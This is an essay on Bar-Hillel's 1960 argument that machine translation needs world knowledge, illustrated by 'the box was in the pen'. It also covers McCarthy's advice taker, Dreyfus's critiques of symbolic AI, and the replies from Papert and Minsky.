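# Bar-Hillel's World-Knowledge Argument and Hubert Dreyfus's Critique of Artificial Intelligence

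## Bar-Hillel's argument that translation requires knowledge of the world

In 1960 the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published a short argument that no computer could translate between languages as well as a qualified person. He argued that a translator needs to know about the world as well as about words and grammar, and that no program had such knowledge of the world. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the argument in two works, in 1965 and 1972, that criticized symbolic artificial intelligence much more broadly. Symbolic artificial intelligence is the attempt to produce intelligence by giving a computer explicit symbols for facts and explicit rules for using them. People in the field long disagreed about whether anyone could write down ordinary common sense in that form.

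### Machine translation in the 1950s

The idea of translating by computer spread through a memorandum that Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. By 1951 Bar-Hillel was working on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in June 1952 he organised the first conference on it there. By his own count, he was then probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, and the year's research cost about three million dollars. These figures come from his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), in which he added that one group at Georgetown University still expected fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian in the near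 future.

In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), Bar-Hillel already wrote that a machine working alone could translate only inaccurately, because nobody had a method by which it could settle which of several meanings a word has. The machine would need either the frequencies of word pairs and word triples across a whole language, which no linguist had, or the ability to learn, which engineers had barely begun to build into machines. Bar-Hillel (1953) repeated this conclusion and estimated that the machine would need trillions of bits of storage unless it could learn. Neither work yet made the argument that later made him famous, that translation requires what readers know about things and people.

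### The box and the pen

Bar-Hillel attacked the goal of fully automatic high quality translation (FAHQT), meaning translation without human editing that is as good as the work of the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. He first set out his case in February 1959, in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), where he challenged the experts to show him where he was wrong. The best-known version, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is an appendix to the 1960 survey.

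Bar-Hillel's example comes from a children's story. Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and John is very happy. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings in English, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who reads English well takes it to mean the playpen, without noticing that there was a choice. The first premise is that the sentence has only one meaning for a competent reader in this setting, so a translator who picked the other would be wrong. The difficulty is in disambiguation, the step before translation proper that determines which of its possible meanings a word has in its context.

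Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could have the whole paragraph, or for the sake of argument a whole book, and still be unable to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. Weaver had claimed in his memorandum that anyone who can see enough words on either side of a word can decide its meaning without doubt. Abraham Kaplan, in a study for the RAND Corporation, had found that two words on each side already remove nearly all the ambiguity that context can remove. Bar-Hillel accepted Weaver's claim for intelligent readers, for whom authors write, but denied that it applies to computers. Associations between neighbouring words are not enough either. A program that links ink with pens would correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would make the same choice, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen".

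Readers work out which meaning of "pen" is intended from their knowledge of relative sizes. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen, so someone who writes the sentence in ordinary circumstances almost certainly means the playpen. (Bar-Hillel allowed for fairy tales and dreams.) Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that a machine must also be able to infer from the sizes which objects can fit inside which. The last premise of the argument is that, as of 1960, no dictionary or program gave a computer this knowledge.

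### The universal encyclopedia and the eight chairs

Colleagues who heard the argument suggested building a system that does have the knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and that this was "utterly chimerical". It would need that much because adding one fact about pens would fix the translation of only one sentence, and the next sentence would depend on some other fact that nobody had thought to enter.

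He then argued that the facts people know are, in a sense, infinite in number. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The person remembers only that there are eight chairs and works out any of the other facts when needed by comparing eight with the number in question.

The infinity therefore comes from inference. No list could hold every fact, but a machine could store a finite number of facts with rules for drawing conclusions from them, and it can compare whole numbers as easily as a person can. Bar-Hillel conceded that one could envisage a machine that made the same inferences as a person, but he denied that anybody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw them in the circumstances in which an intelligent person would. A reader of the story about John could infer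 that the toy box is smaller than a bus, or that it contains fewer than a million toys, but has no reason to do either. The hard part is to draw only the useful conclusion. Bar-Hillel had heard a proposal for a machine of roughly this sort two months before he finished the first version, and had called it half-baked.

### The exchange with McCarthy at Teddington

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spoke at a conference on the mechanisation of thought processes in December 1958, at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described a program he had not yet written, the "advice taker". It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal logic, deduce consequences from them, and act when a consequence took the form of a command. A user could improve it simply by telling it something new. McCarthy proposed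 to say that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

His worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Some premises give locations: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county). Another makes "at" transitive, so that anything at the desk is also at home. Two more are that a person can walk around the home and drive around the county, and there are general rules about what walking and driving achieve. The goal is want(at(I, airport)). The program is meant to deduce from sixteen premises that the man can walk from the desk to the car and then drive to the airport, and that these two steps together achieve his goal. It then issues the first command, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

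McCarthy saw that the deduction was the easy part. Any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in the procedures that chose its premises, because reasoning from everything it knew at once would take too long. He sketched a system that filed information under headings. Given the goal, the program first looks under wanting to be at the airport. If it finds nothing, it tries the more general heading of wanting to be somewhere, which holds the rules about walking and driving, and then the heading of wanting anything at all. He left the exact rules for another paper.

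In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said all this belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained that the example left out time, which matters to a man with a plane to catch, and that its conclusion did not follow, since the man might do better to call a taxi or cancel the flight. But the question he called decisive was how a machine that somehow had "countless millions of facts" in its memory would pick out the few that should serve as premises. He did not think a single program could possibly take any problem it was given and sort all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant. Bar-Hillel raised this relevance problem for symbolic AI, in public and to one of its founders, more than six years before Dreyfus wrote on the subject.

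McCarthy answered nearly all of Bar-Hillel's other objections. By "at" he meant only the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. He had offered the example as a way to think about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. His remark that the premises would already be in memory was meant to explain why he left out ready-made ones such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". People do not remember such a sentence for every pair of places they know, he argued, and giving them to the machine would be cheating. He agreed that a practical system would have to be more complex, but he thought the small case already contained the conceptual difficulties and that complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. Bar-Hillel thought the small case hid the difficulty, because somebody had already chosen the sixteen premises. McCarthy did not explain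 how the program itself would choose them, beyond the filing system he had already described.

Bar-Hillel overstated what the advice taker needed. A program that sorts every fact in the universe for any problem would outdo people, who often fail to find the right premises, as he remarked in the same discussion. McCarthy needed only a program that finds good premises about as often as a person does. It was an empirical question whether headings and sub-headings could achieve even that, and in 1958 nobody had any evidence on it. When another participant, Oliver Selfridge, suggested that the objections were technical and not philosophical, Bar-Hillel agreed that they were "purely technical".

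### How strong the conclusion is

Bar-Hillel was less careful about this in print. The 1960 appendix begins by calling FAHQT a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", and repeats the phrase near the end. In between, he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would find the right meaning of "pen". In the body of the survey he went further and promised an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that FAHQT is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In the matching passage of his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), he had promised a "proof" of non-feasibility, without the word "altogether". By 1960 he seems to have become more modest about the proof while drawing a stronger conclusion from it. Dreyfus later objected that the conclusion wavers between calling FAHQT impractical and calling it impossible.

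The premises support the weaker version. If no program has the knowledge and nobody has a workable plan for supplying it, we should expect failure for some time. To justify "altogether", Bar-Hillel needed a reason why no program could ever have the knowledge. The only candidate in the text is the infinite number of facts, but he had traced that infinity to inference, which he allowed that a machine might perform.

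Bar-Hillel himself pointed out a second gap, that he had "no idea" how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. They might be rare in some scientific texts, and a whole article might contain none. He still held that if they occur at all, a translation service that promises human quality must employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. This does not quite follow from his own standard, which compared the average machine output with the average translator's. By that standard, a machine that fails on one sentence in a thousand might still equal a person who makes other mistakes, so the rate matters. He did offer an estimate, which he called dogmatic, for ambiguous words of every kind. He said that no existing method could safely settle the last five or six ambiguous words in a Russian scientific sentence of twenty words. He also warned against the "80% fallacy"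 of supposing that the remaining fifth of a problem takes a quarter of the effort already spent on the rest.

Bar-Hillel's practical advice depends only on the weaker conclusion. He wanted research to aim at a partnership in which the machine does the routine work and, where it cannot settle a meaning, prints the alternatives for a post-editor to choose from. He opposed the rival compromise, known in the field as "95%", in which the machine produces a smooth, complete text with some undetected errors. Readers would have few clues about which sentences were wrong, and might act on the errors. For the same reason, he did not want the machine to choose a rendering merely because it was the most frequent one.

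### Bar-Hillel's later statements

Two years later, Bar-Hillel took a harder line. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), written for the *Times Literary Supplement*, he called complete automation "wholly utopian" and gave the new example "slow neutrons and protons". The grammar leaves open whether the protons are slow too, but a physicist will usually know. Authors write for readers who have background knowledge and can reason plausibly from it. Bar-Hillel did not believe that any treatment of a text's formal features, however clever, could make up for a lack of that knowledge and the ability to reason from it.

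That July, at a summer school in Venice, Bar-Hillel rejected a possibility he had earlier left open, that a machine could learn what nobody could program into it. In a lecture titled "Why machines won't learn to translate well", part of *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962), he said that a good human translator needs mastery of both languages, general background knowledge, expertness in the field, and intelligence, by which he meant "know-how". He saw no prospect that a computer could acquire these by learning. The celebrated checkers program of the day had only learned to re-rank strategies that its inventor had supplied, and he regarded talk of discovering grammar by "induction" from large bodies of text as magic. Children can learn a language from a few hundred thousand utterances, he argued, because evolution has given them a brain built for language.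 He limited his verdict to learning machines as people then knew them or could foresee them from known principles, and said it would hold only as long as nobody could start a computer off in something like the state of a newborn child.

Bar-Hillel never clearly retracted his position in later writing, but his emphasis changed. Nirenburg (1995) quotes a later essay in which he held that even computer-aided translation seems to require an analysis of what sentences mean. In 1971, in a passage that Wilks quotes in *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence* (1979), he reported near-general agreement that high-quality machine translation "is possible only when" the translating mechanism has, in an appropriate sense, understood the text. This leaves open whether a machine could understand a text in that sense. Marvin Minsky, who had planned the advice taker with McCarthy, also accepted that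 high-quality translation requires understanding. According to Wilks, Bar-Hillel thought he had shown the task to be impossible, while Minsky thought it was now defined and that AI should get on with it.

### Two replies to the example

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which was trying to translate using a thesaurus, answered the first version in May 1959. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959) she complained that English speakers who hear "The box was in the pen" do not understand it. She argued that Bar-Hillel had made a trick sentence by reversing an ordinary one, "The pen is in the box", and that a fair counter-example should come from a real text, with at least a page of its surroundings. Given his admission about frequency, the demand was reasonable. Her solution is weaker. She wrote a long story around the sentence, in which a play-pen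 appears early and the phrase "in the pen" keeps recurring, so that a program that counted phrases could carry the right meaning forward. Real texts often contain such cues, but Bar-Hillel's four sentences do not, and if he was right about his readers, they still understand which kind of pen is meant.

Yorick Wilks, who had built a program that translated English into French, tackled the example directly, though only on paper. In his system, every sense of a word has a formula of basic concepts, which includes preferences about what normally goes with that sense. The preferred contents of a playpen are children, and those of a writing pen are liquid. A box, like a child, is a physical object, whereas a liquid is a substance. The system interprets "in" as containment, compares "box in playpen" with "box in writing pen", and chooses the playpen because it satisfies more preferences. It 
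interprets "The inkstand was in the pen" correctly in the same way, and uses no information about size in either case. Wilks had considered giving every object a size on a scale of one to ten, with boxes at 4, writing pens at 2 and playpens at 5, but rejected the idea as ad hoc.

This weakens the claim about "no imaginable program", since a program with a modest stock of general knowledge would get the famous sentence right. But the method may not work as well on other examples. An ink cartridge is also a physical object, so the preferences Wilks describes would wrongly place it in a playpen in "The cartridge was in the pen." A further entry for cartridges would fix this case, but another would then arise, as Bar-Hillel had predicted. Wilks thought that partial knowledge of this kind would relieve the pressing difficulties of machine translation without having to represent all the knowledge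 in the universe. He agreed that the larger task was intractable, writing that "Bar-Hillel was surely right" on that point.

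## Dreyfus's first use of the argument in 1965: too many facts to search

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus taught courses on knowledge and perception at MIT. According to Philip Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), his students told him that computers had made the philosophers' theories obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's group at MIT would soon have a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the non-profit research organisation RAND. RAND then hired him to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote programs meant to solve problems the way people do. He gave an informal talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued the written version in December 1965, over Newell and Simon's objections.

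In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that research on intelligent machines kept starting with quick success on easy tasks and then stalling. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so kept trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. He thought translation was the clearest failure. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years and had mainly gained a better idea of how complicated language is.

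### What Dreyfus took from Bar-Hillel

Dreyfus used Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey for several purposes, some of them unrelated to the box-and-pen example. On pages 12 and 13 he cited Bar-Hillel's recollection that the first workers on translation solved many problems quickly and concluded that a working system was close, when they had solved only the simplest problems. Bar-Hillel was describing one field, but Dreyfus took his account as a pattern for artificial intelligence as a whole. On page 83 Dreyfus cited Bar-Hillel's wish for people and computers to share the work of translation, and he recommended the same for chess and problem solving, with the person finding the promising line and the machine working out the details.

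On pages 15 and 16, Dreyfus made fun of Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had quoted a failed forecast that a machine would soon read a whole printed page at a glance, and had added that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable print reader five years away. Dreyfus pointed out that more than five years had passed without one. This was a little unfair, since Bar-Hillel was passing on other people's estimates.

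On pages 32 and 33, Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen at length because he thought it very important. He also quoted the claim about an infinity of facts but left out the example of the eight chairs, which explains it. The omission matters because inferring a fact is different from looking it up, and Dreyfus's own addition to the argument is about searching a list.

### Why storing the facts would not be enough

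Bar-Hillel had said that nobody could supply a machine with everything a reader knows. Dreyfus replied, in effect, that supplying it would not help. He argued on page 33 that even if the number of facts were merely very large and someone had stored them all, neither a person nor a machine could search the whole list every time an ambiguous word came up. Yet readers immediately understand "pen" as a playpen, so they must be doing something other than searching.

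This step turns the argument into one about how people think. Dreyfus was attacking an assumption he found in Newell and Simon, that people run through possibilities much as a program does, but too fast for them to notice. His point is close to the question Bar-Hillel had put to McCarthy at Teddington about choosing premises. Nothing in the paper suggests that Dreyfus knew of that exchange, and his bibliography lists only the 1960 survey under Bar-Hillel's name.

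Dreyfus drew his account of what people do instead from chess. One of Newell and Simon's subjects, thinking aloud, says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking each piece in turn, since players consider fewer than a hundred positions per move. This is a poor argument, because an opponent has at most sixteen pieces to check. His better argument was to ask why a player who had been searching unconsciously, quickly and well would stop at the rook and start counting slowly and consciously. And if the unconscious search was no good, he asked, what would the player gain by doing the same search consciously?

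Dreyfus held that the player is guided by what the psychologist William James called fringe consciousness, an awareness of things that affect us although we do not attend to them. People notice the ticking of a clock, for example, only when it stops. The listener does not use the ticking for anything, so Dreyfus added an idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who held that things at the edge of attention change how the thing at the centre looks. To someone who knows a house, its front looks thicker than a façade because he is dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, Dreyfus thought, pieces all over the board make one corner of it look dangerous, and the surroundings of a word make one meaning stand out.

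### Language without strict rules

Dreyfus had a second reason for thinking that a program could not do what readers do, which would hold even if the relevant cues were few. To use the cues, a programmer would have to state in strict rules what each one implies. Dreyfus wrote that people use language precisely, but not by strict rules. He quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein, who denied that our ordinary concepts have real definitions. Wittgenstein said that to suppose they must is like supposing that children playing with a ball are always playing a game with strict rules.

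Dreyfus's own example is the phrase "stand near me". It may mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, but standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Even in context, the phrase does not fix an exact distance, but the listener knows well enough where to stand. Dreyfus called this ability ambiguity tolerance: people understand an expression as precisely as their purpose requires and leave the remaining ambiguity unresolved. The purpose largely determines how they understand the expression, and nobody has to state that purpose, or even be able to.

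Dreyfus took his evidence from Anthony Oettinger, who had built an early mechanical dictionary at Harvard. In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, Oettinger (1963) described a program that lists every structure its grammar allows for a sentence. It correctly finds more than one for "They are flying planes". But Oettinger also gave a sentence about people who apply for marriage licenses "wearing shorts or pedal pushers". This sentence can be parsed with "pedal" as a verb, as in pedalling a bicycle, and the program found several more readings that no reader would think of. Anyone who knows that pedal pushers are trousers doesn't notice these alternatives. Bar-Hillel's point about the meanings of words therefore applies to the structure of sentences too.

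On page 31 Dreyfus quoted Oettinger's finding that English and Russian are far more ambiguous in structure than anyone had expected, along with his doubts about handling them automatically. He left out Oettinger's qualification in the next sentence, that such programs make it possible to study the ambiguity systematically and reduce it, at first with human help and later with better grammars. Dreyfus did not misreport the conclusion, since Oettinger agreed with the main lines of Bar-Hillel's critique and called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". But the evidence shows only that grammar is not enough, and leaves open whether rules of some other kind could supply the rest.

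Dreyfus argued that machine learning offers no way round the problem of rules that nobody can write down. On page 35 he quoted Bar-Hillel's remark in the survey that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would never translate consistently well, and he agreed that a translating computer would have to learn about the world. But the only successful language-learning program he knew of, Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM, learned to pair nonsense syllables such as "DAX" and "JIR", which he considered no more than a conditioned reflex. Learning real words is harder. If someone points at a table and says "brown", a child who has no language yet cannot tell whether the word refers to the colour, the shape, the size or the kind of thing. Dreyfus followed Wittgenstein in answering that the child must already share some of the teacher's interests and activities. Bar-Hillel had based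 his own case against machine learning, in 1962, on evolution instead.

### The horse race

In the last part of the paper, Dreyfus extended the argument from language to everyday judgement, using the example of betting on horses (pp. 68–69). A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus conceded that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and such facts occasionally decide the race.

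A program therefore faces a dilemma. If it examines every fact that could matter to see whether it does, it will never finish the calculation for a single race. If it ignores whole classes of facts so as to finish, it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would have caught. Sampling the ignored facts at random doesn't solve the problem, because the program would need a list of them or a routine for generating them. Such a list is possible in principle for chess, where the rules determine everything that can matter, but nothing determines this at a racetrack. Dreyfus claimed that people escape the dilemma because they can keep this infinity of facts on the fringes of consciousness.

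On page 69, Dreyfus borrowed Bar-Hillel's phrase about infinity but changed its meaning. Bar-Hillel's infinite facts all follow from what a person already knows, whereas Dreyfus's example includes every fact that might turn out to matter, and no rule leads from the number of horses to goldenrod. Dreyfus's version is harder for a programmer to deal with, but Bar-Hillel's argument doesn't support it.

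### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), which accused Dreyfus of technical nonsense on every page. Some of his corrections are factual. Several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by then, and Dreyfus had lost a game of chess to a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT.

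Papert's most damaging point is that a computer does not have to go through its stored facts one at a time. Dreyfus wrote as if it did, like someone who reads the telephone directory from the first page to find a number. If the names are in alphabetical order, a program can find one among a million in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Papert also mentioned hash-coding, in which the program calculates from the name itself where the entry is stored and goes almost straight to it. A store of facts can therefore be enormous and still quick to consult, so the step that Dreyfus added to Bar-Hillel's argument fails as he stated it.

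However, an index only helps someone who knows what to look up. Papert noted that a person who has the number and wants the name would have to read half the directory on average. Similarly, the story about John gives its reader no reason to look under "relative sizes". A program could look under "box" and "pen", but it would find colours, prices and uses there as well as sizes. Elsewhere in the memo, Papert admitted that almost nothing was known about how fast a computer could find the stored items most similar to a given one, a question he thought crucial for retrieving information. His reply therefore refutes Dreyfus's claim about search but does not solve the relevance problem that Bar-Hillel raised at Teddington.

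Dreyfus also assumed that if people do not search, only a machine entirely different in kind from the digital computer could match them. Neural networks have since shown this to be wrong. They run on digital computers and translate without searching a list of facts, and Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, listed translation among the areas where they already outperformed people.

Papert objected to the horse-race example that people overlook things too, so a machine that sometimes misses what some intelligent person would have noticed is no worse off than most bettors. He called the mistake of expecting more of a machine the "superhuman human fallacy", and Bar-Hillel had come close to it at Teddington. The objection refutes the second half of the dilemma as Dreyfus put it, but it does not answer the more modest point that someone who happens to hear about the jockey's fight sees at once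 that it may matter, even though he had never put fights on any list.

Papert objected mainly to the appeal to introspection. He argued that how thinking feels to us does not show how a machine must work to get the same result, or even much about how the brain works. A clear blue sky, for example, looks continuous although the retina registers it with separate cells. Dreyfus had partly foreseen this objection and said that he was relying on the chess player's recorded words, not on introspection. Newell and Simon used such records as evidence of how people think, so Dreyfus could fairly point out to them that this one contains no search before the player mentions the rook. But an engineer who only wants a machine that translates can ignore the point. Dreyfus conceded this on page 62, where he wrote that nothing he had said so far suggested that computers could not process the same information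 "in their own way".

Fringe consciousness does not explain how people select the facts that matter, either. The examples of the clock and the house show that things we do not attend to can affect us, but those things are few and already familiar. Most people at a racetrack have never thought about goldenrod. Saying that they hold it on the fringe, with infinitely many other facts, only means that they would see its relevance if it came up. Until Dreyfus explained why one fact comes to mind and the others do not, he could not rule out that a program might do the same. Papert observed that chess programs already had a separate routine that picked out plausible moves before the main search, and he cautiously compared it to zeroing in.

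Papert dealt with translation only in passing. Dreyfus had argued on page 72 that a computer would be caught in a circle, because it must settle the meaning of every word in a passage before it can settle any of them. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x – y = 99. Neither fixes x or y alone, but together they give 100 and 1. This shows that mutual dependence need not be a vicious circle, though it doesn't explain where a program would get the equivalent of these equations for a story about a toy box. Papert never mentioned Bar-Hillel or the pen, and his planned appendix on infinity was still marked "to come".

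Papert's own view of intelligence bears on Bar-Hillel's argument. He held that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on it, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large. He blamed the modest results so far on a shortage of money and skilled people, noting that all the programs Dreyfus discussed had taken less effort than writing a new programming language. He wrote that even to see, a machine would need to know about light, shadow, perspective, the stability of objects and so on, "not to infinity" but perhaps further than one programmer with one computer could get.

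## Dreyfus's revision in 1972: from facts to situations

Dreyfus returned to Bar-Hillel's argument in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and again quoted it at length. He had used the quotation in 1965 to discuss translation, but in the book it appears in chapter 6 (pages 206–224 of the 1992 reprint), where he attacked what he called the ontological assumption. This is the belief that everything essential to intelligent behaviour can be reduced to "a set of determinate independent elements", meaning separate facts that mean the same in every context.

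Dreyfus now used Bar-Hillel's example to argue that translators do not ultimately rely on facts, whereas Bar-Hillel had used it to argue that they need very many. In the preceding chapter Dreyfus had argued, following Wittgenstein, that a rule never determines by itself when it applies. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means having a high temperature, another that it means peppery, and a third that selects "peppery" when the text has mentioned a peppery dish. But a text about Mexican food may also use "hot" for temperature, so the third rule needs a fourth, and so on. Programmers could stop this regress only with data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. Dreyfus granted that to refute them fully he would have to show that the world does not divide into data of that kind.

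### Minsky's hundred thousand facts

Dreyfus's main opponent in the chapter is Marvin Minsky, who had estimated how much knowledge common sense requires in the introduction to a 1968 collection, *Semantic Information Processing*. Minsky listed the geometry and mechanics of everyday things, the uses and properties of a few thousand objects, and facts about people and organisations. He thought a person knows hundreds of facts about each of hundreds of people, thousands about each of tens of people, and tens about each of thousands, which comes to at least ten thousand facts in each case. He guessed that fewer than ten areas of knowledge have over ten thousand "links" each, and concluded that a machine needs about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told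 readers who doubted this to multiply the figures by ten.

If Minsky was right, the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical would be large but feasible. Minsky proposed to handle the sentence about the box and the pen by building "enough common-sense geometrical physics" into the program for it to treat a box inside a fountain pen as unlikely. He expected organising the knowledge to be difficult, because a classification that suits one kind of problem rarely suits another, but he saw no alternative. He warned that crediting intelligence to a separate ingredient such as insight or gestalt only gives the problem a name.

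Dreyfus replied that Minsky had begged the question by asking how many facts there are. He argued that recognising a chair means understanding how it relates to other objects and to people, which involves the shape of our bodies, the custom of having furniture and our tendency to get tired. None of these can be understood in isolation any more than the chair can. People may therefore never have had to solve the problem of storing and finding a million facts, which may arise only for someone who has first divided their understanding into separate pieces.

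Dreyfus then criticised McCarthy's definition of a situation, in the version of *Programs with Common Sense* that Minsky reprinted, as the complete state of affairs at an instant. McCarthy compared a situation to a point in phase space, which fixes the state of a whole physical system. Dreyfus objected that being at home is not a physical state. A man in his backyard is at home although he is not in his house, and a man in a house he has bought but not yet furnished is not at home. Being at home also normally depends on owning or renting the place, and no physical description of ink on paper amounts to a transfer of ownership.

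This is a fair criticism of McCarthy's definition, but it doesn't yet show that people rely on something other than facts. The fact that a man owns a house is about an institution, but a programmer can write it down as easily as the size of a box. Dreyfus had shown only that many of the facts people use are not facts of physics.

### What was unfortunate about the pen

Dreyfus called Bar-Hillel's point "well taken" but his example "unfortunate". The example depends on a physical fact, the relative sizes of boxes and pens, so it is open to Minsky's answer.

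In two notes to this passage, Dreyfus passed on arguments from the philosopher John Haugeland that defend Bar-Hillel against simpler solutions. One such solution has the program look for nearby words, such as "toy", that suggest a playpen. Haugeland rewrote the story so that this method would fail. Little Johnny sits on the floor beside his pen and draws on green paper with a red pen. When he has finished, he looks for his toy box and finds it inside the pen. Words suggesting each meaning now appear near the last "pen", and a reader still needs to know about sizes to choose between them. This version would be a problem for a program like Masterman's, which counted phrases, but not for Wilks's, which compared a box in a playpen with a box in a writing pen and ignored the neighbouring words.

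Another solution is to remove the ambiguity in advance by writing "pen₁" for the writing instrument and "pen₂" for the enclosure. Haugeland objected that whether a word is ambiguous depends on the language it is being translated into. "Brother" has one meaning for an English speaker, but Tongan distinguishes the brother of a boy from the brother of a girl. He argued that any common noun covers at least two distinguishable states of the universe, and that some possible language could have a different noun for each. A language with no ambiguity relative to any other would therefore contain only proper names, one for every state of the universe, which is absurd.

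So nobody can resolve every ambiguity once and for all. But a translator into Tongan needs only the distinctions that Tongan makes, and whether the sibling is a boy or a girl is an ordinary fact that the text often supplies. If it doesn't, a human translator has to guess too. Haugeland's two arguments support Bar-Hillel's claim that translators need facts, but not the further claim that Dreyfus wanted to make.

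### Groucho Marx and James Bond

Dreyfus took an example for that claim from the linguist Jerrold Katz and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In "The Structure of a Semantic Theory", they observed that "He follows Marx", said in a conversation about intellectual history, cannot mean that he is following Groucho Marx around. They concluded that a complete theory of how settings determine what sentences mean would have to include nearly everything speakers know about the world, since almost any fact helps to disambiguate some sentence. They thought such a theory impossible, though a limited one might work.

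Katz and Fodor still described the setting as a collection of pieces of information. Dreyfus used "situation" to mean the human setting of purposes and practices that determines which facts matter and what they mean, and he thought no piece of information could do this. He argued that the academic situation lets the listener know that "Marx" is Karl, and also which further facts to consider. The man's politics and date of birth become relevant because "follows" may mean that he shares Marx's ideas or only that he came later.

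Dreyfus then applied this to the pen. If someone whispers "The box is in the pen" in a James Bond film, we might take it to mean the opposite of what it means at home or on a farm. We still know the same facts about the sizes of boxes and pens, but we no longer draw the usual conclusion from them. When nothing suggests an odd setting, we assume a normal one and give the sizes their normal significance. Minsky's model of physics therefore depends on an unstated appeal to the situation.

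The Marx example is convincing about relevance, but the Bond example is weaker. People watching the film think of a tiny box in the fountain pen, not a toy box, because they know that spies hide things in ordinary objects. This knowledge is one more fact, and it combines with the facts about size without changing them. Bar-Hillel had also allowed for such cases, since he said only that sizes settle the meaning when someone writes "under ordinary circumstances". Dreyfus's best point is that neither Bar-Hillel nor Minsky explained how a machine would know whether the circumstances are ordinary.

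### Impractical or impossible

Dreyfus accused Bar-Hillel of equivocating when he called high-quality automatic translation "unattainable". The word could mean that no existing or planned machine could store and retrieve so much information. Dreyfus agreed with that claim and thought it strong enough to discredit talk of success in the foreseeable future. The word could also mean that such translation is impossible in theory, as Bar-Hillel's appeal to infinity suggests. Dreyfus thought that claim went too far, because a machine can derive endless facts from a finite store.

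Dreyfus credited Minsky with this last point, although Bar-Hillel had already made it with his example of the eight chairs. The charge of equivocation is still fair. Dreyfus also brought it against Katz and Fodor, who moved from saying there was "no serious possibility" of systematising the knowledge to claiming that a complete theory is impossible.

Dreyfus also withdrew his 1965 claim that no machine could search such a long list. He now allowed that associative memories and hash coding, which Papert had cited against him, might one day let a program access a vast store of facts and consider only a finite number of relevant ones. If translation needs only facts, then, the obstacle is practical. Dreyfus concluded that only someone who rejects the ontological assumption is entitled to claim that it is more than practical.

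### The regress of contexts

Dreyfus's argument starts from a proposal by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA. Weizenbaum recognised that people understand one another only within a shared context, and wanted to program a tree of contexts, with the broadest at the top and narrower ones branching below. Dreyfus agreed that context was important but thought the proposal could not work.

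To determine what "pen" means, a program must identify which facts matter, and that depends on the situation. A person is already in a situation, but a program has to recognise one from its features. There are endless features, such as the number of people present, the temperature, the air pressure and the day of the week. Any of them might indicate some context, and each fits several contexts until its interpretation is settled. The program therefore needs a broader context to determine which features to consider. If it has identified a social occasion, it can consider what people wear and do and ignore the insects in the room and the clouds at noon. But it must recognise the social occasion from features too, so it needs the still broader context of human activity, and beyond that the whole world of human life.

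The programmer could stop the regress by declaring that some features matter in every context and always mean the same thing. Dreyfus thought this would give up the reason for bringing in context. Or the programmer could start with the broadest context, human life, and work down. But Dreyfus argued that nobody can say which facts identify human life, because people take it for granted rather than recognising it by its features. Nor can they list its important features from within, because they need a particular interest to judge which ones are important.

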